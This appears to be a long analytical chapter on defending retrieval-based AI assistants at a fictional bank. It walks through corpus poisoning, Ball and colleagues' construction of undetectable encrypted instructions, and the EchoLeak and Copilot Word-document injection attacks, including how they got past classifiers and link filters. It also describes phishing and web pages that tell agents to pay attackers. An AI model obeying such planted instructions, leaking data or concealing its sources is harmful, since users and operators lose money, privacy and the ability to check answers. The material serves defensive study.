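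These adaptive attacks matter because a defender has to choose a design before the attacker does. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues report that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. RobustRAG's guarantee still applies to adaptive attacks because it covers any text the attacker might write, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit.

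### One million documents and 50 planted ones

A filter has trouble when planted documents are rare, even if attackers never adapt to it. Suppose Larkfield's corpus grows to one million documents, 50 of them planted, and a filter catches 95% of the planted documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

It catches 47 or 48 of the planted documents and misses two or three. It also flags about 10,000 clean documents. The chance that a flagged document is really planted is

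$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.95 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 999{,}950} \approx 0.5\%$$

or about 1 in 200. If staff spent two minutes on each flagged document, the review would take more than eight working weeks for one person. If the software deleted them all automatically, the bank would lose 1% of its corpus, and some of the lost pages might be the only source for a fee or a rule. For half of the flagged documents to be genuine catches, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 clean document in 21,000.

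The published tests don't show this problem, because they include an attack on every question and often plant several texts for each. Running the filter after the search doesn't remove the problem. At 100,000 questions a day and three passages per question, a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of clean passages would drop about 3,000 of them daily.

### What no document filter can settle

Some harm depends on the question and who asks it. Larkfield's training manual on money laundering is useful to staff but dangerous in an answer to a customer who wants to split deposits. A filter that checks the manual on entry can't make a decision that is right for both uses.

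Some harm comes from combinations of documents, like InceptionRAG's paired texts, and a filter that checks one document at a time could reasonably pass each text. Filtering documents also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so models have given unsafe answers even with safe documents.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. The theorem concerns prompts, but retrieved passages are also part of the model's input, so the same reasoning applies to them.

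For their proof, Ball and colleagues design a model that can find and follow instructions hidden in text. Software that generates text chooses each word partly at random. The attacker replaces the random numbers with an encrypted instruction and a puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. Encrypted data looks random, so the resulting text looks like any other text from the same generator. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

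The puzzle has to be quick to set and slow to solve. The one they use is

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Take $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The attacker chose the primes 7 and 11, so the attacker can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate $2^4 = 16$ directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

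The theorem assumes that such time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that nobody can shortcut the squaring without the primes. Another version assumes only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, but the model has to share a secret with the attacker. A third assumes only public-key encryption, but the model has to publish a key attackers can use. In these two versions, the attack defeats any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model.

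Nobody has proved these assumptions. One-way functions can exist only if P and NP differ, which is still an open question. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on primes, but Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles based on lattices, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. If someone found a fast way to solve all such puzzles, the proof of the main theorem would fail. One narrow version of the result needs no such assumption. If the model and the attacker already share a random secret as long as the instruction, the attacker can hide one instruction that no filter, however powerful, can detect.

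Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived. Their theorem rules out a filter that works for every model without access to the model's internals. It does not show that the model Larkfield rents would decode hidden instructions, and a good filter for that model may still exist. The most realistic danger is that a supplier, or someone who tampered with the training, deliberately builds in a hidden response that the bank's filter cannot detect.

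### Raising the attacker's costs

An imperfect filter can still be worth using. Munir and colleagues argue that an attacker facing several different filters has to get the same text past all of them, which is harder than getting it past any one. The ShieldRAG results support this. The attacker who rewrote texts to pass the first filter succeeded 27% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 88% for a similar attack on the undefended system.

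Adding filters has diminishing returns. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of clean documents independently, together they flag about 3%. Their miss rates multiply only if attacks that pass one filter are no more likely than other attacks to pass the next. In Munir and colleagues' tests against the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, 9% of attacks succeeded with all three filters but only 3% with the first two, because the third sometimes discarded honest passages.

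A filter is more useful where planted documents are more common. Suppose all 50 planted documents in Larkfield's corpus are among 20,000 posts from its customer forum, and the bank runs the same filter only on those posts. It would flag about 200 clean posts and 47 or 48 planted ones, so roughly one flagged post in five would be planted. One person could review all the flagged posts in about a day. The filter would still miss two or three planted posts, so the assistant should still take phone numbers only from the bank's official pages.

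## Tests of marking where retrieved text came from

Larkfield can limit phone numbers to those from its official pages if its software can identify which passages came from those pages. A provenance tag can record this. A tag can serve four purposes, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

| Who uses the tag | What for | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| The model | To decide how far to rely on a passage | It prefers the contact page to a forum post with a different hotline number |
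| The software around the model | To limit what a passage can influence | It won't send a statement to an address that came from an email |
| The customer | To check the answer | The reply links to the contact page |
| Staff | To find the cause of a wrong answer | They trace the false number to the forum post and delete it |

### What a signature proves

Anyone can type "Official Larkfield notice" at the top of a forum post, so the bank's software has to assign the tag itself, based on where it fetched the document, and keep the tag separate from the document's text.

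Cryptography helps when documents pass through several organisations. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone changes a fee from 4 euros to 400, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. A content credential combines such a signature with a record of who made the file and how they edited it.

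A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is true or harmless. Last year's fee table still passes the check. A customer can sign a letter that contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and a thief with an employee's key can sign anything. Xu and colleagues list a system called *Proof-Carrying Answers* that extends cryptographic provenance from the evidence to the answer, but a false document with a valid signature would pass through that system too.

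### How models choose between sources

Early evidence suggested that models mostly ignored the signs of quality that people look for. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, in both orders, and recorded which side it took. Adding scientific references to a paragraph tended to make no difference or to make it less convincing. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made it substantially more convincing. The models are now old, and the researchers left out web addresses and publication dates, so they tested writing style and relevance, not labels.

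Naming the source affects which text a model favors. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, so the models could not know the answer from training. They attributed each table to a fictional source. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

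Repetition overturned that ranking. When the researchers included a social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even though the second copy came from the same source. The models' preference shifted by 30 points on average. It shifted by only 6 points when the researchers instead named two social media users above a single copy, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't restore the original ranking. At Larkfield, two copies of a false forum post could therefore outweigh the contact page even if every label were correct.

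Retraining helped more. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and preserved 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source.

Newer models differ widely in how much weight they give to a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers disagree and the model is told how often each has been right before. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The last column of the table shows the effect of the swap, in percentage points, on how often the model chose one observer's version.

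| Model | Identified the more reliable observer | Change after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All five models could say which observer was more reliable, but Qwen3.8-27B never used that information in its choice and GPT-6 Sol always did. Changing whether reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. These scenarios have no correct answer, so a bigger change isn't necessarily better. But operators who want reliability labels to affect a model's choices can't check this by asking it which source is more reliable.

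Instructions can change this. Zhang and colleagues tested two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, first organising the evidence into a structured record and then adding a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle raised the effect of exchanging the records by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. Both models still answered correctly when a trusted check determined the answer.

### Labels on false search results

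*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of provenance tags. Agents searched the web to answer factual questions, and the researchers rewrote the results to contain a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They labelled the results with a source or a reliability rating and told the agents to consider the labels. The table gives averages for six models.

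| Label on the false results | Agents gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |

Changing the rating from "High" to "Low" lowered the rate by less than 5 points. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B, the model that responded most to "Low", fell from 81.4% to 67.2% with that rating and to 74.6% with "High". About half of its improvement therefore came from having a label and an instruction, regardless of the rating.

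This test may understate what a label could do at Larkfield. An agent that heeded the warning had little except its memory to answer from, whereas Larkfield's assistant might have the genuine contact page in the same context. Schuster and colleagues offered a choice between two sources, and the source mattered more in their test. Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models without labels, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which gave the false answer about half the time.

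Asking the model to rate the documents itself seems to add little. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model judge each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answer raised its score from 85.03 to 85.19.

Dates are more promising, because a model can apply them with a simple comparison. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, split passages into single facts and attached different kinds of label to them. On questions about who held a position in a given year, adding the dates when each fact was valid raised the score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then adding confidence scores and notes about disagreements lowered it by 0.005. The dates did not help on questions that required following events through a passage, partly because splitting the passage destroyed its narrative. Questions about a fee table are closer to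 the first kind, so Larkfield has good reason to label its tables with the dates when they apply.

Without an outside label, a model may judge a document's credibility from its style, which an attacker can imitate. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which one of four sources disagreed with the rest. That source gained influence when it described a sound method, and more when it added statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. When asked to review the claim alone, though, all six models spotted one of the impossible statistics, an absurdly narrow margin of error, at least 95% of the time.

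Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for, which an operator would rarely know. They measured reliance on the source that disagreed with the others, on a scale from 0 (following the others) to 1 (following that source). Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid. GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively, which is more selective than the paper's phrase "blanket skepticism" suggests. Two other models relied more on both kinds of statistics.

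### Marking text as data

A tag can also mark text as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, does this inside the prompt. The software can put markers around a document, insert a symbol between its words or encode the whole text. With a caret as the symbol, "your statement is ready" becomes "your^statement^is^ready", and a standing instruction tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. The carets mark the document throughout, but the defence still depends on the model following the standing instruction. Nasr and colleagues bypassed spotlighting, among other defences, with adaptive attacks.

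With an instruction hierarchy, the model learns the boundary in training. The developer trains it on conversations in which instructions from the operator, the user and a document conflict, and rewards it for following the one with the most authority. OpenAI's authority levels and Anthropic's category of "conversational inputs" both describe this kind of behaviour. The training can fail to generalise, as Mishra and colleagues found when they moved hostile messages into retrieved documents.

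ASIDE, an architecture from 2025, changes how the model represents the text. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, and in an ordinary model the word "send" starts with the same list whether it comes from the customer or from a stranger's email. ASIDE rotates the list by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data. For one pair of numbers, the rotation is

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

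so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The result has the same length but points in a perpendicular direction, and later layers can learn to treat the two directions differently. An attacker can't type the rotation into an email, because the software decides which text counts as data. The model still needs training to make use of the difference, and Larkfield can't add ASIDE to a model it rents.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether this kind of separation protects a secret held by an agent that reads hostile web pages. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters leaked the secret in 21.2% of trials with no separation, 38.8% with the page in its own channel and 32.5% with SecAlign, a published defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in that channel. The differences are too close to the variation between runs to show that separation made leaks more frequent, but it clearly didn't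 prevent them. SecAlign did stop a simpler attack, of the kind it was designed for, in all 20 trials.

None of these methods would stop the model from repeating the false hotline number, which is a claim and not an instruction.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Software around the model can use records of where text came from, so that the defence doesn't rely on the model judging every document correctly. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software looks for each one in the input. If an instruction came from an untrusted document, the software either asks the user about it or hides that passage and runs the model again. Against attackers who knew about the defence, this cut one attack's success rate on a web-browsing test from 100% to 8.5%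 for Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The method still depends on the model listing those instructions accurately.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies less on the model's judgement. One model plans the task from the user's request without access to untrusted text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and enforces rules about where information may go.

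Suppose a Larkfield customer types, "Send my March statement to the accountant named in Dana's last email." The planner receives only that sentence and writes a four-step program to fetch Dana's last email, extract the accountant's address, fetch the March statement and send it to that address. The software runs the program and passes the email to the reader, which returns an address. The software also records that the address came from Dana's email.

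Suppose an attacker has taken over Dana's account and hidden in the email an instruction to forward every statement to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the reader, but the reader can't send anything. The planner never receives the instruction, so the program contains no step for forwarding other statements.

The attacker could instead replace the accountant's address with the stranger's. The program would then take the planned steps with the wrong address, which is why CaMeL also needs rules about data. If the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the software combines their sources:

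$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y)$$

In simplified form, a rule lets an action use $z$ automatically only if $S(z) \subseteq A$, where $A$ is the set of sources the operator trusts for that purpose. Larkfield might trust addresses that the customer typed or saved earlier. This address came from an email, so the software asks the customer to confirm it before sending the statement. If the customer approves without looking, the statement still goes to the stranger.

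Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version of CaMeL, with a planner and a reader but without the full system of rules. On the same Llama model and the same attacks, leaks fell to 0%, and the agent completed nine of ten ordinary tasks. The 0% result largely follows from the design, because a reader that never holds the secret can't reveal it. The task result is a favourable estimate of usefulness, because each task took a single step and the plan didn't depend on what the page said. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL's own results show substantially larger losses of usefulness on tasks where the plan does depend on the page.

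Those losses are easy to understand, because if a customer says, "Do whatever Dana's email asks," the planner can't write a program without knowing what the email asks. Shi and colleagues' imaginary bank would cause a similar difficulty, because its agents learn which tools to use from retrieved procedures. Larkfield could let the planner read the bank's own procedures, but would then have to protect those documents as carefully as the standing instruction.

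CaMeL can block an action but can't correct a false answer. If a customer asks for the fraud hotline and the reader extracts the number from the false forum post, the program displays it. No money moves and no private data leaves the bank, so the software has nothing to block. Kang and colleagues raise the same objection to system-level rules, citing misinformation or a phishing link in an email summary. Larkfield could add a rule that phone numbers must come from official pages. The software would withhold the false number, but it could supply the right one only if it also retrieved the contact page. It would still display any mistake on that page.

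### What a citation shows the customer

A link to a cited page lets a customer check an answer, even if the answer didn't come from that page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model might answer from memory and then add a citation that looks plausible. In that case, deleting the cited page might not change the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often six small open models answered from memory even though the retrieved passages contained the answer. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. It depended on the size of the change, falling to 8.5% for the largest Qwen model when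 they moved the date by only two to five years.

The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory, about as often as for answers that came from the passages. A customer who opened a citation for an answer from memory would have found a different date. But the automatic check that Abbas and colleagues used, a standard model for judging whether a passage supports a claim, could not distinguish the two kinds of answer better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the date given in the answer, yet the checker rated these answers as better supported, on average, than answers from the passages.

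A source link also does little good if the model's reply leaves out doubts that appear in its reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that adopted false results from web searches or code warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning about adopted search results, but never warned the user in the answers that followed.

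### Tracing a wrong answer back to its passages

After a customer reports the false hotline number, Larkfield's staff need to find the document that caused it. One approach is to remove each passage in turn and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. In the notation used earlier, the influence of document $d$ on response $r$ is

$$I(d) = \ln P(r \mid i, D_k, q) - \ln P(r \mid i, D_k \setminus \{d\}, q)$$

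A high value suggests that the answer depended on $d$. But if two forum posts give the same false number, removing either one leaves the other in place, and both may score close to zero.

Removing passages also doesn't reliably show whether an answer came from the documents at all. Abbas and colleagues scored methods on how well they distinguished answers based on the passages from answers based on the model's memory, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without all the passages scored 0.79 on average, which the researchers still consider too inaccurate to act on.

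Matching the text of an answer to the passages is simpler. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reports that matching by shared words picked a passage belonging to the same question as the answer 77.5% of the time, and matching by meaning did so 93.4% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the passage caused the answer. For an unusual string such as a false phone number, though, an exact search of the corpus would probably find the post immediately.

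Other methods look specifically for planted text. RAGForensics starts from a reported wrong answer and uses a language model to judge which passages caused it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which doesn't need a reported error. It calculates which words in each passage most affect how likely the model is to answer, keeps the words that recur across several passages, and tests their influence again. Recurring words are often the attacker's chosen answer.

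Chen and colleagues tested both methods on PoisonedRAG attacks with five planted texts per question. At its most sensitive settings, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three small models, and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took just over one second per question and RAGForensics about nine. Sensitive settings also cause more false alarms. With more balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of questions with no attack.

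At Larkfield, 100,000 questions a day would produce about 13,000 false alarms, which is too many for routine use. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where several genuine passages agreed on the answer, because such agreement can look like a coordinated attack. TRACE would also probably miss a single planted document, since its balanced settings require a phrase to recur in at least four passages. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

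Tracing is more useful after a complaint, when staff know the answer is wrong. At Larkfield they would begin with a log of the passages the assistant read for that question. They could hide the suspect post from the search, ask the question again and see whether the answer changed. If it didn't, another copy might have taken the post's place, or the number might be coming from an earlier message or the model's memory.

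If a provenance tag records which account uploaded the post, staff can find the account's other posts, including those that use different wording or target questions nobody has asked yet. They can then remove those posts from the index and from any notes an agent saved after reading them.

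## Records of deployed assistants

Larkfield's staff can look up the passages their assistant read before it gave a wrong answer, but people outside the company see only the answer. A reporter who shows that a real product gave harmful advice proves that such a failure can get past all of the product's safeguards, which a laboratory test can't prove. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, because companies rarely publish how many questions their assistants answered well and reporters choose striking answers. It also rarely shows which component caused the error. A customer quoted the wrong fee would see the same number whether it came from a missing page, a failed search, a misread table or the model's training.

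### Official pages and unlawful advice

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of its MyCity website. In *Mayor Adams releases first-of-its-kind plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised them easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages." These were the city's own pages, so outsiders had no ordinary way to add to the corpus.

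Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), businesses that followed some of its answers would have broken the law. According to these answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The city responded with a notice telling users not to treat answers as legal advice and to check them against the linked pages, as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024). The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take.

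The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found a different problem, inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about trash disposal for businesses, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Changing the word order in a question about summer camps, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also changed the result.

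The city put negative feedback on the chatbot at around 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71% of rated responses. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 negative ratings, out of only 70 ratings on more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. The city's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only the roughly 3% of answers that were rated, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to leave a rating. The city also claimed more than 95% accuracy, but when the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, they got rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. At about 1,100 questions a month, even the highest of those rates would leave about 80 without an accurate answer.

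The public record doesn't show whether better curation would have prevented the unlawful advice. If the pages written for business owners didn't cover housing vouchers, adding the rule might have helped. The inconsistent refusals are harder to attribute to the documents, because the same question should retrieve the same passages unless someone has changed the corpus. The auditors noted that staff kept updating the underlying data, which might explain some of the variation. But the chatbot also told users when refusing that it covered only city government topics, so a check meant to reject off-topic questions may have been rejecting legitimate ones.

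In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

### A chatbot that contradicted the airline's own page

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for the discount and didn't get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

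Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A link to the correct fee table therefore may not protect Larkfield when its assistant quotes the wrong fee.

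There is little evidence that an AI model invented the policy in this case, though people often cite it as an early example of that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance and failed to keep it in line with the policy. If so, good curation would have prevented the error, because someone would have checked the stored replies against the policy page. If a language model instead misread a correct page, editing the page might not have helped.

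New York is considering a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service and let customers talk to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rule would also bar their systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, whatever the cause.

### One email to a workplace assistant

Outsiders couldn't edit New York's pages or Air Canada's, but they can add a document to an employee's inbox by sending an email.

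Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct an attack on it that researchers at Aim Security developed. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot puts confidential details from the employee's context into the web address of an image. The employee's software then sends that address out when it tries to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

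The attack had to get past three safeguards. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it resembled an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links written in one format but not in another. The software also blocked images from unapproved websites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the attacker's address. The email included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not show the employee the source.

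Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May and announced it in June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The only known attackers were the researchers, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

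Curation could have prevented the leak by excluding outside emails from the context whenever Copilot was reading internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, but acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier has accepted a contract needs both the supplier's email and the contract. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, writes that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the leak, so a company that can't exclude outside email can instead prevent answers from loading images.

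### A document that copies its own instructions

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated further attacks on Copilot in 2026. The table is based on iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

| Where Måløy put the instructions | What Copilot did | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that a user asks Copilot to summarise | Saved an unwanted memory that carried over into work sessions | A fix for every customer |
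| An email from outside the organisation | Changed times in a calendar summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or reported a false cyberattack | A fix that requires the organisation to turn on a flag for external senders |
| A Word document used as a source | Halved the figures in a report and copied the instructions into it | Two fixes, neither of which solved the problem |

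The email fix relies on a provenance tag, and it does nothing for an organisation that leaves the tag switched off.

The Word attack needs no access to the victim's account. The attacker hides instructions in white text on a white background, and Word removes the formatting before Copilot reads the text. For the attack to work, the victim has to use the file as a source for a new document, or Copilot has to find it while searching the victim's stored files. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an employee who uses an infected market analysis to write a financial report. A colleague later uses that report as a source, and the instructions alter the colleague's figures too, even if the original file is gone.

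Måløy reported the attack on 6 March. Microsoft released a first fix on 3 April, and by 9 April Måløy had confirmed that it stopped the original wording and had found another that worked. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI had trained against its own automated attacker. OpenAI's high scores on injection tests still allow for some failures, and one persistent person found one in a widely used product. Måløy published the findings on 28 July, while the attack still worked, but withheld the exact wording.

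Removing invisible text from outside files would stop this version of the attack at the first document. The attack would be harder to stop at the second, because the infected report comes from a trusted colleague and a rule that admits internal documents would let it in. A provenance tag would help only if the new report inherited the tags of all its sources, as values do in CaMeL.

The instructions don't spread by themselves. As The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out, each new infection requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while the infected file is in its context. If an infected report is a source for $m$ later Copilot documents, and the instructions copy themselves into each with probability $s$, it infects an average of

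$$R = m \times s$$

new documents. If Larkfield's staff reuse each report four times and the copying works half the time, $R$ is 2 and the number of infected documents grows. If it works 20% of the time, $R$ is 0.8 and the chain usually dies out. Larkfield can lower $m$ by having staff draft from a few checked source files, while $s$ depends mostly on the model and the software around it.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft uses several layers of defence and advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review Copilot's output. Måløy doubts that a better model can solve the problem, because a model has to read hostile text to judge it, and reading it already influences the judgement. Software that restricts a model's actions avoids that difficulty but doesn't help much here, because the employee asked Copilot to write numbers in a report.

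### False entries in saved memory

An assistant's saved memory can include a user's preferred writing style, details of past projects and standing instructions, according to Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026). MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes an entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, on attempts to plant instructions or preferences in this memory.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* includes an example from the security company Forcepoint of how an attacker might plant a false memory in an assistant. The assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that such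 delays make attacks harder to investigate.

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers. In an attack called MINJA, researchers planted false records in an agent's memory just by asking it questions. According to TechRadar, they planted the records more than 95% of the time and achieved the attack's goal more than 70% of the time on three small or older models. A later paper on agents that handle health records pointed out that those tests used idealised conditions. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft found ordinary businesses adding website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that also instructed the visitor's assistant to remember the business as a trusted source.

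Forcepoint proposes curating memory like any other corpus. Software would record where each memory came from, give it a risk score and hold it for the user's approval if it contradicted an earlier one. In the travel example, there might be no earlier memory to contradict, but the sudden appearance of an unknown company would raise the score. Larkfield could go further and bar its assistant from ever taking a phone number or payment detail from memory.

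### Attacks by criminals

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and hidden text that could lead an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this attack, but the report doesn't mention an assistant that obeyed the text, so it doesn't show that the attack works. Barracuda didn't state how widespread the campaign was.

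Judging the email by its sender wouldn't have been enough, because it came from a public-sector domain, had a trusted spam score and looked like internal correspondence. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an assistant reads a message and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web, where anyone can publish a page. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites. One site posed as documentation for programming software. In hidden text, the attackers told coding agents that they had to buy a 3-dollar licence to fix an error, and directed the payment to themselves.

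Zscaler tried the site on its own test agent with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The tests don't show how many real agents paid. An operator could have prevented the payment by limiting a coding agent to official documentation, or by requiring approval for every purchase. The low price may be deliberate, since a company might exempt small amounts from approval.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Hidden text told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first. In Zscaler's tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. The test was small, but it is direct evidence that adding a trusted document can protect an assistant from a deceptive one.

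More such attacks are likely. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. It has few human readers, so some researchers suspect it is aimed at AI systems, which might encounter its articles in training or in a web search.

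NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, a study of four chatbots by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of responses repeated disinformation. It also found that 8% of responses referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

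The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. NewsGuard phrased its questions in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The last two pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Neither study used a sample of ordinary questions, so an operator can't use either rate to estimate how often its own users would receive the network's claims.

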